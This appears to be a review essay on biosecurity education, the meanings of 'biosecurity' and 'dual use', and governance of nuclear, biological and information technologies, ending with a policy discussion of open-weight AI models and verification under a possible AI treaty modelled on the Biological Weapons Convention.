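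Jane Johnson, another contributor, is more concerned with the classroom. Science students are used to problems with a correct answer, and many of them find ethics vague or consider it a matter of opinion. Johnson argues for role-play. In an exercise on the mousepox study, for example, one student might play the head of the laboratory, who needs a publication, and another the journal editor. Others could represent the agency that wants to reduce the mouse population and a defence official who has just read the manuscript. The students have to find reasons that the others will take seriously, and they discover that the scientist's point of view is one among several.

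Role-play suits Rappert's broader aim better than a lecture does. Students practise making judgements under pressure, and they can argue that the risk is exaggerated, which partly answers the worry about enrolment. But role-play requires time, small groups and a teacher who can manage the argument, so it is hard to offer to three hundred first-year students.

### From awareness to prevention

Supporters of education assume that scientists who know about misuse will act differently, and that this will make weapons less likely. There is little evidence for the first assumption and almost none for the second.

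The American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick distinguished four things that an evaluator of a course can measure: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently, and whether that behaviour produced the result the organisers wanted. Revill and Mancini report a good result on the first measure, as 99 per cent of respondents approved of the trial lectures described in their chapter. This is useful to know, because hostile audiences would have ended the project, but it is easy to approve of a lecture that commits nobody to anything, and people often do so without changing what they do.

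The best evidence on behaviour is still the 2007 AAAS survey, which shows that concern about misuse can alter what scientists do. It does not show that teaching produced the concern, and it relied on self-reports.

Revill and Mancini admit that prevention is hard to measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one life scientist in 100,000 would at some point help to make a weapon, and that a course halves this risk. Among 10,000 people who take the course, the expected number of offenders falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The chance of finding no offenders is about 90 per cent without the course and 95 per cent with it. An evaluator who found none would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the course worked, even though it halved the risk.

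History offers a rougher test, and the results are discouraging. The trained scientists who staffed the Soviet biological weapons programme understood how biology could serve as a weapon, and many believed officials who said the United States had a secret programme too. Wouter Basson, who led South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme under apartheid, was a cardiologist, a member of a profession with one of the oldest ethical codes in the world. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were the work of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years on anthrax vaccines at an American army laboratory.

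These cases show that expertise and professional training are not enough to prevent misuse. They are weaker evidence about the kind of education Rappert had in mind, because none of these people, as far as anyone knows, had taken part in an open discussion of the BWC and their own responsibilities. Even so, a seminar seems unlikely to have made much difference in a Soviet weapons institute.

Education is more likely to influence people who mean no harm than a determined weapons maker, because it only has to draw their attention to risks, not change their intentions. A researcher who knows the mousepox story may see sooner that an experiment could produce something dangerous, and may ask for advice before starting it or publishing. A reviewer with the same knowledge will ask better questions. Nobody has measured this benefit properly either.

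### Education since 2010

International interest was growing as the last of the three books went to press. Rappert had presented goals for education to the BWC's member states in 2008, when oversight and education were on the agenda of their annual meetings. The states agreed that year that formal requirements for seminars or courses, possibly with mandatory parts, could help to carry out the treaty, but they did not oblige themselves to introduce any.

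The US National Academies describe a workshop in Warsaw in November 2009, where more than sixty people from almost thirty countries discussed how to expand teaching about dual use. The State Department had asked IAP, the global network of science academies, for such a meeting, and paid for it through a programme intended to keep biological materials safe from accidents and theft.

Rappert (2011), in *A teachable moment for biological weapons*, urged the BWC's members to take up dual-use education at that year's review conference. He considered the treaty a valuable forum for promoting both national and international efforts. The conference made education and awareness-raising a topic of its yearly discussions of science from 2012 to 2015, but continued to leave the teaching to governments and universities.

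Much of the practical work came from Bradford. A course to train teachers began in 2011, and short courses followed in former Soviet states and the Middle East. The main product was *Preventing Biological Threats* (Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2015), a free 446-page textbook with a companion handbook of exercises. Its 21 chapters include one by Graham Pearson on the web of prevention, as well as national cases from Denmark, Jordan, South Africa and Canada. The editors thank science education specialists for asking at the start whom the book was for and how it would reach them, which were two of Rappert's five questions.

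The handbook uses team-based learning. Students take a short test alone and then again as a team. Each team then discusses a scenario with several possible answers, chooses an answer and defends it. In another exercise, the teams make posters and present them to the class. Tatyana Novossiolova, one of the editors, ran such a seminar at a university in Rabat, Morocco. She also compared students who had learned actively with students who had heard lectures, by asking both groups which of several statements best defined the dual-use dilemma. This is a better test than asking whether they enjoyed the session, although a student who can define the dilemma may still handle it badly.

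Canada's foreign ministry and Britain's defence ministry paid for the textbook, and one of its chapters describes how the FBI reaches out to scientists and amateur biologists. Both facts bear on Rappert's doubt about enrolment. Government money does not make the lessons wrong, and Whitby and colleagues state that the views are the authors' own. But students in Rabat or Amman might reasonably ask why Western security ministries are paying for their ethics classes, and a good teacher would allow that question.

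Requirements to teach about misuse have appeared more slowly than teaching materials. The American oversight policy of 2014 required universities to train people who worked with the agents and toxins on its short list, which left out most biologists. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers far more people. It requires research institutions, universities, medical institutions and other employers to include biosecurity rules and knowledge in their training, and to develop the ethical awareness of students and staff. But the law also covers a wider range of subjects, from epidemics to invasive species, so an institution could comply without mentioning weapons.

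In the same year, scholars at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University worked with IAP on the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*. Education and training is one of the guidelines' ten principles. They call for scientists at every level, from students to senior researchers, to know the relevant laws and international obligations, and they give institutions a share of the responsibility. The guidelines are voluntary, and each country or institution can adapt them as it likes.

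Teachers have meanwhile tried podcasts, free webinars, pop-up lectures and exhibits at museums and science festivals, and in 2024 Dando co-edited another textbook, with Lijun Shang and Weiwen Zhang. A university that wants to teach the subject no longer has to write its own course. Finding room for one in a crowded degree is harder, and the BWC's members have so far put little pressure on universities to do so. In 2025 the chairman of their working group proposed encouraging ethics teaching, but this would not be binding, just as the states' statement of 2008 was not.

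## The meaning of biosecurity and dual use, and the fit with other technologies

People who want to teach scientists about biosecurity do not agree on what the word means. Rappert opens the 2009 volume he edited with Gould by describing three international conferences in early 2008 where he encountered this disagreement. At a symposium in Australia, speakers used the word for subjects as different as laboratory security, outbreaks among livestock and the diagnosis of infections. Some treated biosecurity as a source of worry and others as a condition to achieve. In Kampala, Uganda, many of the scientists knew the word from controls on genetically modified crops.

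The third conference, in Budapest, was the Second International Forum on Biosecurity. One group of participants considered a proposal for a high-level committee to clarify the term "biosecurity". They rejected the proposal and chose to drop the word and speak instead of minimising the natural, accidental and deliberate spread of disease. The forum's final report still used the word frequently.

### Why Rappert offers no definition

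In his opening chapter, Rappert sets out three premises: that the word "biosecurity" gets its meaning from how people use it as well as how they define it, that people dispute biosecurity because they dispute security, and that understanding these differences is more useful than trying to resolve them.

Sociologists distinguish between what something is and what it does. A vague word like "biosecurity" can bring virologists, vets and police officers into the same room, and sometimes under the same budget. A call for a precise definition can also have another purpose. One participant told Rappert that the Budapest proposal was partly meant to give newcomers, especially those from outside the West, a place to raise their concerns. At the Australian and Ugandan meetings, some speakers used the word to criticise richer countries, saying that Western companies and health agencies undermined biosecurity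 by taking disease samples from affected countries and sharing few of the benefits. Indonesia had stopped sending out H5N1 bird flu samples in 2006 over this complaint.

Ben Steyn, who advised South Africa's surgeon general on chemical and biological defence, argued in Kampala that Africa's endemic diseases are a far greater threat than deliberate attack. He wanted scarce money to go to natural disease, and thought that training scientists to work safely would also give proportionate protection against theft. A better definition of biosecurity would not settle this argument, because Steyn could accept any definition and still object to the spending.

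Steyn's case is strong against expensive measures but weaker against cheap ones such as record-keeping. Some East African laboratories that handled haemorrhagic fever viruses reportedly kept no record of what they held or who worked with it. In an article for SciDev.Net, Gould and Egwang called it "immaterial" whether African states face bioterrorism, since preventing the misuse of biotechnology is in the interests of all Africans. But they also wanted measures that laboratories could afford and that did not compromise research, so their practical advice is close to Steyn's.

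An English outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease clearly shows why it matters to understand the different meanings of biosecurity. In August and September 2007 the disease infected cattle near Pirbright, a research site shared by a public institute and a private company. Investigators found it highly likely that the virus had come from the site, and a leaking drain was the likely source. Nobody suggested that anyone had released the virus on purpose. Weapons specialists would call this a failure of biosafety, but the Health and Safety Executive called its report *Final Report on Potential Breaches of Biosecurity at the Pirbright Site 2007*. The title makes sense to farmers, who have long used "biosecurity" to mean keeping disease away from animals and crops. A reader who assumed the weapons specialists' meaning might think the report was about an intruder.

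### China and New Zealand

Chinese has separate terms for biosafety and biosecurity, while French and Spanish use one term for both. *The Importance of China as a Biosecurity Actor* (Barr, 2009) explains that *shengwu anquan* means biosafety, while the newer *shengwu anbao* means protecting pathogens from theft and misuse. Michael Barr interviewed scientists and officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and many of them did not know the newer term or gave widely varying accounts of it. The new term had not yet led to a separate practice. A 141-page booklet that Beijing's hospital laboratories received shortly before the 2008 Olympics covered only *anquan*.

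The people Barr met had their own reasons for putting disease first. A microbiologist told him that the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003 was as important to China as the attacks of 11 September were to the United States. The government responded by building new high-containment laboratories, but management and training lagged behind. In 2004, staff at a Beijing institute wrongly believed that a batch of SARS virus was inactive and moved it into an ordinary laboratory. Eight people were infected, and one of them died. Barr concludes that Chinese scientists needed to think about misuse as well as safety. His evidence also supports Steyn, because better safety practice was the more urgent need.

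China's 2021 law, known in English as the Biosecurity Law, has since made the vocabulary harder to follow. Its Chinese title uses *shengwu anquan*, which Barr translates as biosafety, but the law also covers biological weapons.

The government page *Biosecurity in New Zealand* defines biosecurity as protecting the economy, the environment and people's health from pests and diseases, and explains that the country relies more on agriculture and its natural environment than any other developed country. Treasa Dunworth, a lawyer at the University of Auckland, argues in the 2009 volume that preserving these natural resources is a far more pressing issue than dual-use research. According to Rappert's summary of her chapter, New Zealand's scientists appear to have ignored the dual-use debate entirely, partly because they associated it with bioterrorism. Gould found that the same association led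 scientists in South Africa to reject the term and resist dealing with the underlying issues.

Neither government became less committed to the BWC as a result. A state can carry out its treaty obligations without sharing the American view of the threat. But a web of prevention also needs scientists, and they are harder to involve without that shared view.

### Can law and funding do without a definition?

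An obvious objection to Rappert's approach is that lawmakers and funders need a precise definition of biosecurity. A criminal law has to specify what researchers may not do, and a funding programme has to specify which projects qualify. If biosecurity can mean locks, fruit flies or vaccines, a minister can double spending on it without securing any dangerous laboratory cultures.

The book has a partial answer, because a law can specify what it covers without settling what biosecurity means everywhere. Britain's Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001 attaches duties to a list of pathogens and toxins. McLeish and Nightingale (2005), in *The Impact of Dual Use Controls on UK Science*, counted 19 viruses, 18 bacteria and 11 toxins on it. The World Health Organization likewise defined *laboratory* biosecurity for its 2006 guidance without needing farmers to accept the definition. Rappert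 declines to give a unifying definition, but he explains that most of the volume concerns the intentional spread of disease, in line with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

The answer works less well for comparing countries. A table of national spending on biosecurity covers different things for different countries unless its compilers impose a single definition. They still have to choose that definition, though understanding why usage differs helps them do so.

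### What makes something dual use

Everyone accepts that the same knowledge can do good or harm, but the term "dual use" has two senses. The older one contrasts civilian and military uses, and the newer one contrasts beneficial and harmful uses. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that these distinctions do not match. For example, an army's use of a psychoactive drug to treat post-traumatic stress disorder is military but beneficial, while a cult's production of toxins is civilian but harmful.

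Harris, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), notes that European export law uses the older sense of dual use and the US National Academy of Sciences the newer one. Her Maryland group's proposal for research oversight goes further by including accidents. The choice of definition affects who has to act. Export law mainly concerns people who sell and ship goods, while the Maryland definition also covers careful scientists whose experiments might go wrong.

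Ronald Atlas and Malcolm Dando proposed a more practical division in 2006, according to what someone might misuse:

| What could be misused | How | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | A civilian plant hides a weapons programme | Inspection and transparency |
| Agents and equipment | Someone steals, buys or diverts them | Export controls and domestic oversight |
| Knowledge | Someone applies published research to a weapon | A culture of responsibility among scientists |

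By this division, inspection suits a case like the Soviet programme but not the mousepox study, where the danger lay in the published result.

Caitríona McLeish, Rappert's co-editor on the 2007 volume, thinks that such analysis often rests on a poor picture of how technology develops. Many writers assume that a discovery leads directly to an application and then to a weapon. If that were true, stopping a paper would stop the weapon. But people also need equipment, money, an organisation and skills that they can learn only in the laboratory. Harris supports McLeish in *Concluding Observations*, writing that modified pathogens have become cheaper and easier to make, but that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively is still much harder than most people believe.

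McLeish also objects that analysts shift between materials, intentions and physical features when they call something dual use. An official might worry about a fermenter because of the toxin inside it, its owner's plans or its size. The official would have to test the contents, investigate the owner or measure the tank, depending on the concern, so a policy that confuses these concerns may lead the official to check the wrong thing. Feakes and colleagues report that McLeish finds three models of dual use in existing policy. She accepts that the models complement one another to some extent, but worries that they may exclude people who could help and lead to unhelpful competition.

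To test how controls affect scientists, McLeish and Paul Nightingale had earlier sent questionnaires to 128 people, mostly British scientists working with listed agents, and received 68 usable replies. The respondents reported four abandoned research projects and some difficulty in obtaining pathogens, but less disruption than others had reported from the United States and Germany. One reason was that many laboratories already had suitable procedures, either for safety or because they feared animal rights extremists. Of the respondents, 71 per cent said their institutions had monitored the acquisition of dangerous material before the 2001 law. This supports Steyn's claim that safety measures can also provide security.

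The survey was less encouraging about a culture of responsibility. Only 32 per cent of respondents thought codes of conduct worth considering, and McLeish and Nightingale found that many could not see how a code would strengthen biosecurity. The respondents were more senior and better connected than most British scientists, so other scientists may have found the new rules harder to follow.

### Nuclear, biological and information technology

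Harris's 2016 study, which she edited for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences with contributions from James Acton and Herbert Lin, is the most systematic comparison of biological governance with that of other technologies. In her conclusion, she ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biological and then information technology. She also lists 27 kinds of national and international control and marks which exist for each technology. The last row of this table counts her entries.

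| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| What a weapon requires | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One of more than 125 listed agents, or a new one | Usually just a computer |
| Who has the technology | A limited number of countries | Many laboratories, public and private | Almost anyone |
| Kinds of control, out of 27 | 21, and one partial | 25 | 5 |

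Harris considers biology harder to govern than nuclear technology, although biology has more kinds of control. One of the two kinds it lacks is international oversight of what states do with their materials, which the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear technology. The number of kinds of control is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a web of prevention. Some of the kinds counted for biology also rest on a single example, such as a Danish law or the journals of one scientific society.

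Harris concludes that no common approach can work for all three technologies. In her view, governments accept limits on themselves only if the stakes are high enough, and so far the risk to human lives has mattered most. If governments don't broadly agree about the threat, they want a reward, such as access to peaceful technology. By 2016 cyberattacks had disrupted Estonia's banks and destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but she knew of no deaths from them, and states that used cyberweapons did not want to give them up.

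### Artificial intelligence

The comparison with artificial intelligence (AI) comes from writers other than Rappert. *Technology threatening biosecurity* (2026), a chapter in a book on the law of chemical and biological weapons, examines how AI and synthetic biology complicate definitions of dual use. AI is taking over repetitive analysis that assistants and junior researchers used to do, and it could help someone design agents with artificial characteristics. The BWC already bans such agents if they have no peaceful justification, whereas an export list covers them only after officials add them. The loss of assistants may also matter, because a web of prevention relies partly on colleagues who notice when something is wrong.

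In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) start from older debates about nuclear, biological and chemical technology and ask how researchers, developers and decision-makers can prevent the misuse of information technology. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is closer to McLeish. It treats science as a social system in which institutional culture, economics and politics help determine whether anyone asks if an AI tool could do harm.

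Atlas and Dando's categories only partly fit AI. The data centres that train the strongest models are facilities, and their specialised chips are equipment that governments can subject to export controls. An inspector can find a large data centre more easily than a hidden fermenter, but cannot tell from the building what the chips are computing. The trained model is harder to classify. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are information that anyone with a copy can send anywhere, but they also do work, as equipment does. A capable model supplies some of the skill that a person would need to make use of a scientific paper. This weakens McLeish's reassuring point that knowledge alone does not make a weapon, at least for harm that someone can do entirely on a computer.

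### What remains after a model's release

Some layers of protection disappear if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to make the model worse at hacking, then publishes the weights.

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. Once the model is released for others to copy, these measures protect only against people who still use the developer's own service. Material left out of training is missing from every copy, so leaving it out is a more durable safeguard than a filter on a website. But someone with enough skill and computing power can train a copy on the missing material, or simply give it the relevant documents to read.

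The remaining layers are outside the model. Companies that host it for customers can monitor its use, software makers can repair flaws it might exploit, and the police can prosecute people who break into computers. Someone who runs a private copy avoids the hosting companies' monitoring, and the police usually get involved after the damage is done. For cyberattacks, then, much of the burden moves from the model's developers to the people who defend against the attacks.

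More of the web would still work if the danger were a biological weapon. Someone who got advice from a downloaded model would still need a pathogen, equipment and a place to work. Harris also describes how major American and European suppliers of synthetic DNA introduced voluntary screening of orders in 2009 to stop customers from using them to create dangerous agents. The web is therefore better suited to preventing the misuse of AI in biology than the misuse of AI in general, because a person needs to take physical steps to turn biological advice into harm.

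Some of the general ideas also apply to AI. Reviewing a model before release resembles reviewing an experiment before it starts, and the reason for doing so is stronger because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Developers can share responsibility for misuse, as scientists do. But a few companies hold much of the most advanced capability. Their commercial interests may conflict with caution, and international agreements bind them only through national law. The web of prevention also developed around a treaty that had already made biological weapons illegal, whereas states have agreed to no comparable general ban on hostile uses of AI that other measures could support.

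### The BWC as a model and as a warning

The BWC can serve as a model for such a ban because its drafters prohibited purposes rather than technologies. A list of forbidden AI systems would soon be out of date, and most capable systems have lawful uses. A ban on particular hostile purposes could cover systems that nobody has built yet. States could also agree on it before they knew how to verify it, as they did in 1972. If the BWC's negotiators had insisted on inspections, there might have been no treaty, and so no agreed rule for governments to hold one another to.

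The history of the BWC is also a warning against delaying verification. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme, and members have been trying to add verification since the 1990s. Harris describes how American officials worked during the negotiations to limit the protocol's effect on secret biodefence work and on the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries. AI developers would have similar reasons to resist inspectors, because model weights are trade secrets and, increasingly, military assets. Once companies and armies have organised their work around secrecy, inspections become harder to introduce.

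The two readings are compatible if a treaty affects different governments differently. A ban without inspections gives governments that intend to comply a common rule and a reason to pass national laws, but it offers little protection against a government prepared to lie. The case for negotiating AI verification from the start therefore depends on how much damage one such government could do and whether inspectors could detect a violation without learning the secrets that states and companies most want to keep.
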